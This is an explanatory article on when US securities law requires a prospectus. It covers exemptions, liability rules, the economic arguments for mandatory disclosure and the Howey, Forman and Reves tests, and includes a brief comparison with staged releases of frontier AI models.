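# When an offering must come with a prospectus: purpose tests, professional-only exemptions and their use for frontier AI releases

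## What is a disclosure threshold, and what happens when an offering crosses it?

A disclosure threshold is a legal test that decides whether a seller must publish a formal account of itself and what it is selling before the sale. The best-developed thresholds are in securities law. A company raising money by selling shares to the public must normally first produce a prospectus, a document that describes the company, the shares and the risks. The company and its directors are liable for errors in it. The company usually needs no prospectus to sell the same shares to a handful of pension funds, and a bakery never needs one to sell bread. The exact boundaries between these cases matter to sellers because a full prospectus is slow and expensive to prepare, but a seller who wrongly goes without one may have to give the money back.

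In the United States, the *Securities Act of 1933* (1933) governs offerings of securities. Its purpose is to provide "full and fair disclosure" about securities and to prevent fraud in their sale. Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from the Act. A security is a financial instrument of a kind the Act lists, including shares, bonds, notes, options and, much more loosely, any "investment contract". The issuer is whoever issues the security or proposes to, usually a company but sometimes a government or trust. An offering is a proposal to sell something to one or more buyers. That could be a share, a crypto token or paid access to a software service, but the Act's duties apply only to offerings of securities. The regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 and which took over administration of the Act from the Federal Trade Commission.

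### Registered or exempt

A seller must either register every offer and sale of a security with the SEC or have an exemption. Loev and Gillies observe in *What Constitutes a Security and Requirements Relating to the Offer and Sales* that many people do not realise this, and that the rule covers even a private sale to one person. An entrepreneur who sells a tenth of her company to her uncle has therefore made an offering under the Act. The sale is probably lawful, but only because an exemption covers it.

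To register, the issuer files a registration statement with the SEC, and the prospectus is essentially the part of that statement that goes to buyers. Section 5 of the U.S. Congress' *Securities Act of 1933* (2023), as amended, divides the process into three periods. Before filing, the issuer may not offer the security. Between filing and the date the statement takes effect, it may make offers but not sales, and any written offer must meet the requirements for a prospectus. After that date it may sell, as long as a full prospectus reaches the buyer before or with the security. By default, the statement takes effect twenty days after filing, but the SEC can shorten the wait, and an amendment normally restarts it.

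The statutory definition of "prospectus" is wider than the everyday one. It covers any letter, advertisement or broadcast that offers a security for sale, except bare notices of where to get the official document. A company that mails a sales brochure in place of the official document has therefore sent an unlawful prospectus.

### What goes into a prospectus, and who is liable for it

FindLaw's *Securities Act of 1933*, a plain-language guide, groups the contents of a registration form into four categories: the company's business and property, the security on offer, the management, and financial statements certified by an independent accountant. Schedule A, the list that the U.S. Congress attached to the Act, is more specific and has 32 items. The issuer must identify its directors, its chief officers, everyone who holds more than 10 per cent of any class of its stock, and its underwriters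 (the firms that buy the issue to resell it, or sell it on the issuer's behalf). It must state the price, the commissions, the pay of directors and officers, and how it plans to use the money. It must also supply a balance sheet no more than 90 days old and, usually, profit and loss figures for three years. Quite a few of the items concern self-dealing. For instance, the issuer must disclose any interest that a director or large shareholder had in property the company recently bought outside its ordinary business.

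Schedule A does not require a discussion of risk as such. The SEC may add to the schedule's list by rule, and it used that power to require the long "risk factors" chapter in today's prospectuses. It may also reduce what it requires. Companies that have sold securities to the public must then file regular reports under a companion statute of 1934, and according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*, the agency has proposed cutting the number of senior officers whose pay and perks those companies must detail.

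A prospectus differs from a marketing document mainly in its liability rules. If the registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that it needed, section 11 lets anyone who acquired the security without knowing of the fault sue. They may sue everyone who signed the statement (the issuer, its top officers and most of its board must sign), every director, every underwriter, and any accountant or other expert for the part that expert certified. The buyer does not usually have to show that they read the document. Every defendant except the issuer can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what the statement contained. The standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property. The issuer has no such defence and is liable even for an honest mistake.

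Damages depend on how far the price fell. Suppose a buyer pays $20 a share at the offering, the error becomes public, and she sells at $12 before suing. Her starting claim is $8 a share. If the defendants can prove that $5 of the fall came from a general market slump, the claim drops to $3.

Section 12 gives buyers two further claims against the seller. One is for false or misleading statements in a prospectus or a sales conversation, and the seller must prove in its defence that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. The other applies even without a falsehood, when someone sells a security in breach of section 5, with neither registration nor exemption. The buyer can return the security and recover the price with interest, less any income received on it, but must sue within a year of the breach. If the security loses value during that year,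 the buyer can therefore pass the loss to the seller. Section 14 voids any term by which a buyer waives the Act's protection, so the seller cannot avoid these claims by having customers tick a box agreeing that they do not need a prospectus.

### Judging the document or judging the product

The SEC does not judge whether the security is a good investment. It can hold up a registration statement that is incomplete or inaccurate on its face, and can suspend one that proves to contain a false statement, but a business with almost no chance of success may sell its shares if it describes its prospects accurately. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* (2020), section 23 of the Act, registration does not mean that the SEC has "passed upon the merits" of a security, and it is unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise.

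Lawyers call this disclosure regulation, under which a seller may sell after telling the truth about the offering. Under merit regulation, an official decides whether the product is fit for sale, as happens with new medicines. American securities law contains some of both. State "blue sky laws" came before the federal Act, and a number of them allowed officials to reject offerings they thought unfair. Congress left these laws in place in 1933, but has since barred states from imposing merit conditions on "covered securities", which include shares listed on the national exchanges. State officials may still refuse other offerings on their merits.

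Some of the Act's exemptions also seem to substitute an official's review of the terms, or supervision of the seller, for a prospectus. An issuer that exchanges new securities for old ones, or for legal claims, does not have to register them if a court or an authorised official has approved the terms as fair after a hearing open to the people receiving them. Insurance policies are exempt if a state insurance commissioner supervises the insurer.

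### Purpose, audience and size

Three kinds of test do most of the sorting.

A purpose test classifies an offering by whether people offer or buy it as an investment or for use. A share in a theatre's profits is an investment and a season ticket is for use, even if each costs $500 and helps pay for the theatre's new roof. In the United States, courts decide hard cases by asking whether the offering is an "investment contract", using a test from the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey decision.

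An audience test depends on who may buy. The oldest in the Act is section 4(a)(2), which exempts sales by an issuer "not involving any public offering", known as private placements. According to the American Bar Association's *Exemptions From Registration* (2017), buyers can qualify by having enough knowledge and experience of finance and business to weigh the risks and merits themselves. Because knowledge is hard to check, the SEC's rules rely on a more mechanical category, the accredited investor. These investors' sophistication and ability to absorb losses are supposed to make the protections of registration "unnecessary", a word that Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) quotes from the SEC. Audience also matters in registered offerings. Before filing anything, a newer company below a revenue ceiling may sound out large institutions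 but may not lawfully approach the public.

Size tests depend on the amount raised or the number of buyers. The SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024, last reviewed in January 2026) lists ceilings of $5 million for crowdfunding (small public offerings through a registered website or broker), $10 million in twelve months under Rule 504, and $75 million under Regulation A, whose procedure resembles a lighter registration. The statute gives lower figures, $1 million for crowdfunding and $50 million for the exemption behind Regulation A's upper limit, but the SEC has since raised both.

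In practice, exemptions combine these tests. Crowdfunding rules limit the total raised and also what each investor may put in, based on that person's income or wealth. Under Rule 506(b), a common form of private placement, the issuer may sell to any number of accredited investors but to no more than 35 others in any 90 days. Disclosure duties also increase in steps, so an exempt offering often requires a lighter document instead of none. An issuer in the upper of Regulation A's two tiers, which allows offerings of up to $75 million, must file audited accounts every year, and a crowdfunding issuer must also report annually.

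### The order of the questions

A lawyer works through these questions in a fixed order. Suppose a brewery wants to raise $8 million for a new building.

The brewery's first idea is to sell membership cards that give the holder cheap beer for life. The lawyer starts by asking whether the cards are securities. If people buy them for the beer, they probably aren't, and consumer law and the ordinary law of fraud apply instead of the Act. If the brewery advertises that early cards will soon resell for triple the price, the cards are much more likely to be securities.

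The brewery's second idea is to sell shares, which are clearly securities, so the lawyer looks for an exemption. She starts with the security itself. Section 3 of the Act exempts whole classes of securities, including government bonds, securities of banks and charities, and certain commercial debts of up to nine months. Brewery shares are not exempt, so she next considers the transaction. A sale to five wealthy backers could be a private placement. A sale only to residents of the state where the brewery is incorporated and does its business could use an exemption for offerings within a single state. At $8 million, the issue is too large for crowdfunding but fits under Rule 504 and Regulation A. If the brewery wants to sell to anyone in the country and cannot meet the conditions of any of these exemptions, it must register the offering.

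Some duties always remain when an offering is exempt. A Rule 504 or private-placement issuer must file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. Rule 504 offerings are not "covered securities", so the brewery may still need approval from a state official with power to judge the offering's merits. Resales are a separate matter, because an exemption for a transaction does not cover later sales of the same shares. An ordinary investor may generally sell on, but someone who buys from the issuer with a view to distributing the shares counts as an underwriter and cannot use the exemption for ordinary resales. Without that rule, an issuer could sell everything to one friendly professional, who could sell it to the public the next day.

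The rules against fraud still apply to nearly all exempt offerings. Section 17 makes it unlawful, in the offer or sale of any security, to run a scheme to defraud or to obtain money by an untrue statement or a misleading omission. The U.S. Congress had to add a line restoring section 17 for the classes of securities exempted in section 3, because that section lifts the Act in general, whereas section 4 exempts transactions only from section 5 and so leaves the fraud rules in place. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Exempt Offerings* confirms that states can also pursue fraud, even where an exemption prevents them from requiring registration. Buyers do lose the protection of section 11, because its near-automatic liability attaches only to a registration statement. An exempt seller can therefore volunteer less, but what it does tell buyers must be true and must not mislead by omission.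 If the thing is not a security under the purpose test, however, neither section 17 nor the rest of the Act applies.

### The same problem with AI models

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and several laws define the class by the amount of computation used in training. Developers seldom release such a model to the whole public at once. They use it inside the company, then let outside testers probe it, then offer it to selected customers, then open it to anyone who signs up. Some also publish the weights, the model's trained numerical parameters, which anybody can then download and run and which the developer cannot recall. Not every model goes through all these stages. At each one, somebody has to decide whether the developer must tell the public what the model can do, how it performed in tests and what safeguards it has, or need only inform the people getting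 access. As in securities law, the decision could depend on what the developer offers the model for, who may use it, and how large it is, measured by computation or number of users. But the people at risk are partly different, because a bad share mostly hurts whoever holds it, while a model can help its user injure someone who never agreed to anything and whom the user's expertise does not protect.

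## Why make sellers disclose at all?

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose much more than most sellers. Mahoney points out in *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems*, a 1995 law review article, that people who sell ordinary goods and services must avoid false claims about them but rarely have to volunteer information. Lawyers and economists have given several reasons for treating securities differently. The choice between those reasons affects the exemptions, because a reason that justifies a prospectus for one kind of sale may not justify it for another.

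### Sellers who know more than buyers

Sellers usually know more than buyers about what they are selling. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to show how much damage this can do ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). In a background paper for the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, which Akerlof shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

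His central example can be restated in dollars. Suppose the cars in a town are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. If everyone could see every car's quality, and buyers had enough money, all the cars would be sold. The average car would go from an owner who values it at $10,000 to a buyer who values it at $15,000, a gain of $5,000.

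Now suppose only the owners know the quality. At a price of $10,000, anyone whose car is worth more than that keeps it. The cars on offer are then worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth $5,625 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and therefore 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. No cars are sold, even though every car has a buyer who would value it more than its owner does.

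Akerlof concluded that dishonesty costs more than the sum cheats take from their victims, because it also prevents honest business. In a share market, sound companies would be unable to raise money because investors could not tell them from bad ones.

This does not by itself justify a disclosure law, because Akerlof also described private remedies, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. In one example close to securities, the promoters of a new factory or plantation in India would approach an established "managing agency", whose reputation encouraged outsiders to invest. According to a survey he cited, these agencies controlled about two-thirds of the net worth of India's public limited companies. He warned that such private remedies can concentrate power.

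The private remedies also seem to work less well for shares than for cars or refrigerators. A manufacturer can guarantee its refrigerators because few fail in any one year. If a company guaranteed its own share price, it would have the least money when everyone claimed. A brand name works because a disappointed customer buys elsewhere next time, but a promoter who sells one company to the public may never need those customers again. Underwriters and auditors, however, return to the market repeatedly and lend their reputations to issuers, much as the managing agencies did.

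### Why good sellers might disclose unasked

In Akerlof's model, car owners cannot prove that their cars are good. If they could hire a mechanic whom buyers trusted, the owners of good cars would do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences of this idea in separate 1981 papers. Their result, known as unravelling, is the main theoretical argument against compulsory disclosure.

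Suppose that sellers' goods are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Sellers can prove their quality for free. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average of 50, so every seller above 50 can get a higher price by disclosing. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers realise that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing, and so on down, until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Buyers end up fully informed without any law requiring disclosure, because they infer that a seller who stays silent has the lowest quality.

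If proof costs money, the process stops before every seller discloses. If it costs 5, for example, only sellers above 55 gain from disclosing at first, since they must have more than 50 left after paying for the proof. Their departure lowers the average quality of the silent group to 27.5, which makes disclosure worthwhile for everyone above 32.5. The cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 10, and sellers below that stay silent. A seller with a quality of exactly 10 is indifferent, because disclosing leaves 5 after the cost of proof, and buyers also pay silent sellers 5, the average of qualities from 0 to 10. The cut-off t therefore solves t − 5 = t/2.

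A law that forced this last tenth of sellers to disclose would achieve little. Buyers already pay these sellers the right price on average, and those with goods worth less than 5 would leave the market because proof would cost more than the goods. But the cut-off is always twice the cost of disclosure, so many more sellers stay silent when disclosure is expensive. If it cost 30, everyone with goods worth less than 60 would stay silent, and if it cost 50 or more, nobody would disclose.

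### Where unravelling fails

The unravelling argument assumes that sellers can prove what they say, but much of what investors want to know about a company is impossible to prove. An auditor can confirm how much cash it has but not whether people will buy its next product. If a bad company can make the same optimistic forecast as a good one without penalty, investors learn nothing from the forecast and Akerlof's problem returns. Laws against fraud help by punishing lies. But they are much narrower than laws that compel disclosure, and someone who accepts the unravelling argument can support fraud laws while opposing mandatory disclosure.

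Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Suppose that proof is free again, but that half of all sellers, spread evenly across the range, do not know the quality of what they are selling. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or does not know, so informed sellers with poor goods can stay silent, and the cut-off settles at about 41 instead of 0. A start-up that publishes no estimate of its future costs may be withholding an alarming one, or may never have made one.

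Some buyers don't notice when a seller stays silent. If they assume that a silent seller is average and pay 50, and disclosure again costs 5, every seller below 55 will keep quiet. Their goods have an average quality of 27.5, so these buyers overpay by 22.5 on average. Experienced investors presumably ask why a company has left out its cash flow, but a person who has never read a set of accounts won't know it is missing.

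Quality in the example is also a single number, whereas a company has hundreds of relevant numbers and can choose which to present. One company might report its growth in customers, another its revenue before certain costs, and a third its profit in its best quarter. Even if all three told the truth, an investor could not rank them. A compulsory list, such as the 32 items of Schedule A, makes omissions easier to spot because readers know what should be there.

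### Repeated research and help for rivals

Even if issuers had good reasons to disclose information, they might disclose too little for investors as a group. The law professor John Coffee made the best-known version of this argument in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* (1984). Information about a company is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it does not use it up and it is hard to stop others from benefiting. An analyst who discovers that a company is worth more than its price can profit by buying shares, but buying them pushes up the price and reveals the discovery to others. Because analysts cannot keep the full value of their work, they leave some useful research undone.

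Investors also waste money by duplicating some of each other's research. Suppose that forty funds are considering a company's shares, and each spends $50,000 working out how much of the company's revenue comes from its largest customer. Together they spend $2 million on a figure that the company's accountant could have supplied in an afternoon. Funds spend much of that money trying to learn the figure first, and one that learns it a day early gains mostly at the expense of whoever trades with it. Coffee argues that compulsory disclosure works like a subsidy to research, because the company supplies the basic facts once and analysts can spend their time interpreting them.

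In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel discuss how one company's disclosures can benefit others. If an oil company announces that a well is dry, investors also learn something about the neighbouring company's land, and rivals may learn where not to drill. The company that drilled the well bears the cost of publication but receives only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to keep the result to itself. Every company might prefer that all of them publish their results rather than none, but no company wants to go first. The argument covers effects on investors and competitors, but does not address bystanders injured by a product.

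Easterbrook and Fischel also considered standardisation. A company gains little by adopting a reporting format that nobody else uses, even if everyone would benefit from a common one. This seems right, but it shows only that somebody should set a standard, which a stock exchange could do through its listing rules. Easterbrook and Fischel were cautious about how far either argument justified a government mandate.

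### Promoters who pay themselves

Mahoney thinks the main purpose of compulsory disclosure is to stop people who raise money from secretly passing it to themselves. He thinks the arguments above, which all treat disclosure as a way to get prices right, are mistaken about both the history of the law and its best justification.

He begins with the company promoters of Victorian England. A promoter would find a business, set up a company to buy it, choose the company's first directors and sell shares to the public to pay for the purchase. Often the promoter secretly owned the business already. To hide his profit, he might first sell the business through a chain of associates at rising prices, a practice known as "loading". He could then truthfully state in the prospectus that the last person in the chain had paid almost as much as the new company was about to pay. Other promoters took a fee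 from the seller, sometimes as much as half of the money raised, and left it out of the prospectus. The promoter Albert Grant took 20 to 30 per cent in three cases that reached the courts in the 1870s.

Promoters have continued to use the trick. Mahoney cites a 1994 American case in which one group bought an apartment building for $770,000 and sold it to another for $989,000. The second group formed a corporation and sold the building to it "at cost". Investors in the corporation sued, claiming that the sale between the two groups was a sham.

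Unravelling does not easily solve this problem, because the promoter who decides what to disclose is on both sides of the sale. He is not trying to get the best price for the company, and his secret profit may be worth more to him than a better reputation for the shares. A ban on false statements does not easily solve it either, because the promoters made sure each statement was literally true. English judges instead borrowed from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. They held that a promoter owed the company a duty of loyalty and had to reveal his interest to either independent directors or the investors. Parliament turned this into a general list of compulsory disclosures in the Companies Act 1900, and Congress borrowed heavily from the English statutes in 1933. This is why so many items in Schedule A concern self-dealing.

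The two theories require different disclosures. If the aim is accurate prices, investors need management's forecasts and the current value of the company's assets, because prices already reflect most of what is known about the past. If the aim is to catch self-dealing, they need to know what the company paid for its assets, when it bought them and from whom. An old purchase price is a poor guide to a factory's current value, but it is very useful for judging whether a director sold the factory to the company for too much. Mahoney argues that the SEC has drifted towards the aim of accurate prices and has required too much disclosure as a result.

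His history is more convincing as an account of where the law came from than as a limit on what it should do now. He admits that Congress gave the SEC power to add to the list. The issuer's liability for honest mistakes also fits his theory awkwardly, since today it usually makes one innocent group of shareholders compensate another. He explains that the rule made sense for new companies, where investors hoped to get their money back before it reached the promoter. His theory also deliberately leaves out managers who are honest but lazy or incompetent, although they can lose just as much of an investor's money.

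### Letting issuers choose

Mahoney argues that promoters and investors would probably agree to this kind of disclosure if they could bargain in advance, because investors will not hand money to a promoter whose interests they cannot see. But if both sides want it, they may not need a single compulsory set of rules.

Romano (1998), in *Empowering Investors*, proposed letting American companies choose between federal securities law and the law of a state, much as they already choose which state's corporate law governs them. Foreign companies selling shares in the United States could choose another country's law. Each company would have one regulator and would have to tell buyers which. Romano expected competition to improve the rules. Professional investors would pay less for shares under a weak regime, so founders would lose money by choosing one. Regulators who wanted to attract companies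 would then have to offer rules that investors valued. A regulator without competitors has no such test of whether its requirements are worth their cost.

The most serious objection is the spillover argument. Merritt Fox, a law professor who replied to Romano in 1999, pointed out that a company counts the help its disclosures give competitors as a cost, although much of that help benefits the economy as a whole. A company choosing its own rules will therefore choose too little disclosure, and its investors may agree, since they also lose when a rival gains. Romano answers that large investors hold shares in many companies, including rivals, and so want the amount of disclosure that is best for the whole portfolio. This only partly answers the objection, because founders, who choose the regime before a first offering, usually have most of their wealth in one company, and some of the benefit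 goes to customers and to private firms in which the large investors own nothing.

Romano returned to the proposal in *The Need for Competition in International Securities Regulation* (2001), where she answers her critics and draws on research into how American states compete over corporate law. The comparison is useful, but corporate law mostly governs relations between a company and its own shareholders, so it offers little guidance on information that outsiders use. Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether the federal statutes made investors better off, and the statistics do not settle the dispute between Romano and Fox.

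### Documents that nobody reads

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a more basic objection in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They looked at compulsory disclosure in many fields, from loans to medical consent, and argued that it rarely helps the people it is for. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, sellers must explain them clearly, and buyers must read the explanation, understand it and use it to decide. Most people do not want to study a long document before each decision, and they face too many documents to read them all. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure rules because each one costs the government very little and offends fewer people than a ban.

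This is surely close to how ordinary people treat a prospectus. Defenders of securities disclosure reply that ordinary people do not need to read it. Suppose a prospectus discloses that a company's main patent expires next year. Fund managers and analysts notice and will not pay more than $14 for a share they would otherwise have bought at $20. The price falls to about $14, so a dentist who buys shares without opening the prospectus still benefits from the professionals' reading, because she pays the lower price too.

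The reply depends on her paying a price that informed people have set. That is plausible for a large company followed by many analysts, and the SEC has for some years allowed such companies a quicker form of registration. It is much less plausible for a small company selling shares to a few hundred local people at a price it chose itself. No fund manager reads that company's prospectus, and one who read it and disliked it would not buy, which would leave the price unchanged.

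### Where each reason would put the threshold

The lemons argument only roughly supports a purpose test. It applies wherever buyers cannot judge quality and guarantees or brands do not reassure them, which is often true of shares and seldom true of bread. But it also applies to some things people buy for use, including Akerlof's cars, so hidden quality alone would not justify limiting mandatory disclosure to investments.

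That line is sharper under the agency argument. A shareholder entrusts money to people who will decide how to spend it, while someone who buys a loaf entrusts nothing to the baker. On this view, the duty to disclose should begin when a seller takes money to use on the buyers' behalf, whatever the seller calls the thing sold. Someone who pays for a seat in a theatre that does not exist yet is somewhere in between. The same argument gives some support to private placements. Mahoney notes that a promoter who wants to keep his purchase price secret can raise money from institutions, which can bargain for themselves. He also thinks that a knowledgeable lead investor with a large sum at stake can protect others, although presumably only if they buy on the same terms.

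Unravelling suggests that the need for a compulsory prospectus depends on who the buyers are and how large the offering is. Professionals notice when a company leaves something out and can refuse to buy until they get it, so the case for a compulsory document is weakest when they are the only buyers. The cost of proof matters most for small offerings. If a full prospectus costs $1 million, it takes 20% of the proceeds of a $5 million offering but 0.5% of a $200 million one. In the example with qualities from 0 to 100, the first cost would stop many good sellers from disclosing, while the second would stop almost none.

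Coffee's argument fits professional-only exemptions badly. Professionals are the people who duplicate research, so their expertise doesn't reduce the waste. The waste depends on how many of them study the same company and how actively its shares trade. Five funds that negotiate directly with a company can share one set of documents, but five hundred that trade its shares with each other cannot. This suggests basing the threshold on the number of holders or the volume of trading instead of the first sale. A post on LexBlog goes further, arguing that first sales may need no compulsory disclosure because promoters already have strong reasons to tell investors what they want to know. Mahoney's promoters are an obvious counterexample, because they had equally strong reasons to hide their own profits.

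Basing the rule on spillovers would move the threshold again, towards companies whose results help investors learn a lot about other companies. Neither the buyers' wealth nor the amount raised measures how much investors can learn this way. They might learn more from a large private company with three professional shareholders than from a small listed one with ten thousand, yet an audience test would exempt the large company.

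If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, another weakness of an audience test is that it waives the prospectus for the buyers most likely to read it and requires it for those least likely to. That makes sense when both groups buy at the same price, because the professionals' reading protects everyone. When only ordinary people are buying, a longer prospectus will probably help them less than a limit on how much each may lose, as in crowdfunding.

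## How do US courts decide that something is bought as an investment?

Congress put "investment contract" on the Securities Act's list of securities in 1933 without defining it. The term came from state blue sky laws, which did not define it either, so judges had worked out its meaning case by case. In 1920 Minnesota's supreme court described an investment contract as a way of laying out money to secure income or profit from its use, and courts later applied the idea to schemes involving rabbits, silver foxes and vineyards. The US Supreme Court built the federal test on those cases. Its main rulings concern oil leases, orange groves, payphones, flats and a farmers' co-operative that borrowed from the public.

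### Oil leases sold by post

In *SEC v. C. M. Joiner Leasing Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court considered a scheme in McCulloch County, Texas. A driller named Anthony had collected oil leases on about 4,700 acres by promising to drill a test well. The Joiner company took over about 3,000 of those acres in return for financing the well, and tried to raise the money by mailing offers of small parcels to more than 1,000 people across the country. About fifty bought, at $5 to $15 an acre, and most spent $25 or less.

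The lower courts found what amounted to fraud but refused to stop the sales, because a lease was an interest in land under Texas law. The Supreme Court reversed because the sales letters promised that the company would complete a well where it would show whether the land on offer held oil. The letters also urged readers to invest, and they never mentioned what drilling would cost a buyer. A well cost $5,000 or more, so someone who had paid $25 was unlikely to drill one. The promise meant that, rather than just getting a lease and a long wait, buyers were paying for a development project as well as the lease.

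The Court concluded that judges should look at the terms of the offer, how the seller distributes it and the financial inducements in the pitch. It thought it fair to judge promoters' offerings "as being what they were represented to be". It noted that courts had treated even cemetery plots as securities when they became objects of speculation.

### The orange groves

The Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946) turned this approach into the test that American courts still use. The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of citrus a year in Florida, kept half and sold the other half to help pay for more planting. Most buyers lived outside the state, and many were guests at the company's resort hotel beside the groves. The company told them that the groves had earned 20% in the 1943–44 season and that a buyer could expect 10% a year over ten years.

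Each buyer got a deed to a narrow strip of land, with 48 trees to the acre, and the offer of a service contract with a sister company. The contract usually ran for ten years, gave the sister company full possession of the land, and did not let the buyer cancel. Buyers could not enter the land to market the crop without permission. They ordinarily had no right to any particular fruit, because the companies pooled the harvest and paid each owner a share of the net profits. Thirty-one of the buyers held an average of 1.33 acres each, too little to farm economically.

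In *Securities & Exchange Com'n v. WJ Howey Co* (1945), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had treated all this as a sale of land with a contract for its upkeep. It distinguished *Joiner*, reasoning that the oil leases were worthless unless the promotion succeeded, whereas an orange grove has an established value. The Supreme Court thought this difference was irrelevant. The buyers had no wish to occupy or farm the land, and the deeds were a convenient way to record each buyer's share in a large citrus business.

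The Court defined an investment contract as a scheme in which someone invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of others. Every element must be present, and each has led to disputes.

The buyer usually invests cash, but lower courts have accepted other things of value. The buyer must give up the cash or other thing of value in order to get the return. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a compulsory pension plan funded entirely by the employer was not an investment contract. The workers were selling their labour mainly to earn a living, and the pension was a small and uncertain part of what they got for it.

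The groves were clearly a common enterprise because the companies pooled the fruit. Other schemes are harder to classify, such as a broker trading forty clients' money in separate accounts, where one client can gain while another loses. Some appeals courts would find no common enterprise there, because they require investors to share profits and losses. Others require only that each client's fortunes depend on the broker. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

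In *SEC v. Edwards* (2004), the Supreme Court held that "profits" include any return investors seek on their money, whether fixed or variable. Charles Edwards's company sold payphones for about $7,000 each, leased them back for $82 a month, or roughly 14% a year, and promised to refund the price at the end of the lease. About 10,000 people invested $300 million. The phones did not earn enough to cover the payments, so the company depended on money from new buyers, and it went bankrupt in 2000. An appeals court held that a fixed payment was not a profit, and that buyers with a contractual right to it did not rely on anyone's efforts. The Justice Department, representing the SEC, argued from earlier cases that Congress had meant to regulate investments in whatever form they took. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the payphone deals were investment contracts. It observed that promises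 of low risk particularly attract elderly and inexperienced investors, and that promoters could otherwise escape the Act by promising a fixed rate.

Courts have relaxed the last element, that profits come "solely" from the efforts of others, because a literal reading would let a promoter avoid the Act by giving each investor a trivial job. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit asked instead whether people other than the investors made the significant efforts that decided whether the enterprise succeeded. The element still excludes many purchases that are investments in the ordinary sense. Someone who buys silver bars hoping that the price will rise is investing, but her profit depends on the silver market, not on the dealer's work. The Ninth Circuit held in 1980 that such sales were not investment contracts.

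### Shares bought to live in

The leading case on buying for use is *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975). It concerned Co-op City, a subsidised housing co-operative in New York that had about 50,000 residents at the time. To get a flat, a tenant had to buy 18 shares per room in the non-profit company that owned the buildings. At $25 a share, a four-room flat required $1,800. Tenants could not use the shares as collateral or transfer them to anyone who did not live there. Each flat had one vote, however many shares came with it. A departing tenant had to offer the shares back at $25 each.

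In 1965 an information bulletin estimated the average monthly charge at $23.02 a room. By July 1974 the charge had reached $39.68, largely because construction had cost far more than planned. Fifty-seven residents sued for securities fraud, claiming the bulletin had falsely promised that the builder would absorb such increases. They could sue under the federal securities laws only if their shares were securities.

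The residents' simplest argument was that the Act lists "stock" and the company had sold them stock. The Supreme Court replied that the name was not decisive, because these shares paid no dividends, could not rise in value and lacked the other usual features of stock. The residents also argued that they had bought investment contracts, and an appeals court had found three sources of profit: residents could deduct part of their monthly charge from their taxable income, they paid much less than the market rent, and income from shops on the site might reduce their charges. The Supreme Court rejected all three. Many homeowners can deduct mortgage interest, and the low rent was a state subsidy. The shop income was too small and speculative to count, and the bulletin had not mentioned it. The Court held that the securities laws do not apply to a buyer who wants to use or consume what she is buying,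 and the residents had bought their shares to get a home.

Three justices dissented. The residents lost their securities claims under the purpose test, without any ruling on whether the bulletin had misled them.

### Notes, where motive is one factor of four

The Act also lists "any note", meaning a written promise to pay. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets* points out that the word covers everything from a bond on a stock exchange to the paper a customer signs when buying a household appliance on credit. Nobody considers the appliance buyer's note a security.

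The Supreme Court set a separate test for notes in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990). A farmers' co-operative in Arkansas and Oklahoma, with about 23,000 members, sold notes to raise money for its general business. Holders could demand repayment at any time. The co-operative adjusted the interest rate every month to keep it above what local banks paid, and sold the notes to members and non-members as an "Investment Program". It provided no collateral or insurance. When it went bankrupt, some of the holders sued its auditor.

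The Supreme Court held that the notes were securities, but it did not apply the Howey test. If every note had to qualify as an investment contract, Congress would have had no reason to list notes separately. The Court instead presumed that a note is a security unless it strongly resembles one of several familiar kinds of ordinary lending, such as consumer credit or a home mortgage. Judges compare them using four factors:

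- **Motive.** If a reasonable seller would be raising money for a business and a reasonable buyer would mainly want the return, the note is probably a security. If the parties are financing a consumer purchase or covering a short gap in cash flow, it probably isn't.
- **Plan of distribution.** An offer to a broad section of the public points towards a security.
- **Public expectations.** If the public would reasonably see the note as an investment, a court may treat it as one even where the economics of the particular deal suggest otherwise.
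- **Other protection.** Insurance, collateral or another system of regulation may reduce the risk so much that the Act is unnecessary.

All four factors supported treating the co-operative's notes as securities. But when the factors conflict, a profit motive may not be enough. In 2023 the Second Circuit held that notes from a loan of nearly $1.8 billion to a drug-testing company were not securities, although investors had bought them for the return. Only institutions could buy the notes, the borrower had pledged collateral, and bank regulators had issued guidance on such loans. Under the Reves test, who can buy a note therefore helps determine whether it is a security, before any exemption is considered.

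### Whose purpose counts

People buy the same thing for different reasons. The trial judge in Howey found that 51 people had bought groves but only 42 had signed service contracts, so some of the other nine may have wanted to grow oranges themselves. The Supreme Court held that this made no difference, because the Act covers offers as well as sales and the company had offered the whole package to everyone. This approach is also practical, because a seller must decide whether to register before it knows who will buy, and it can control what it offers but not what each customer intends.

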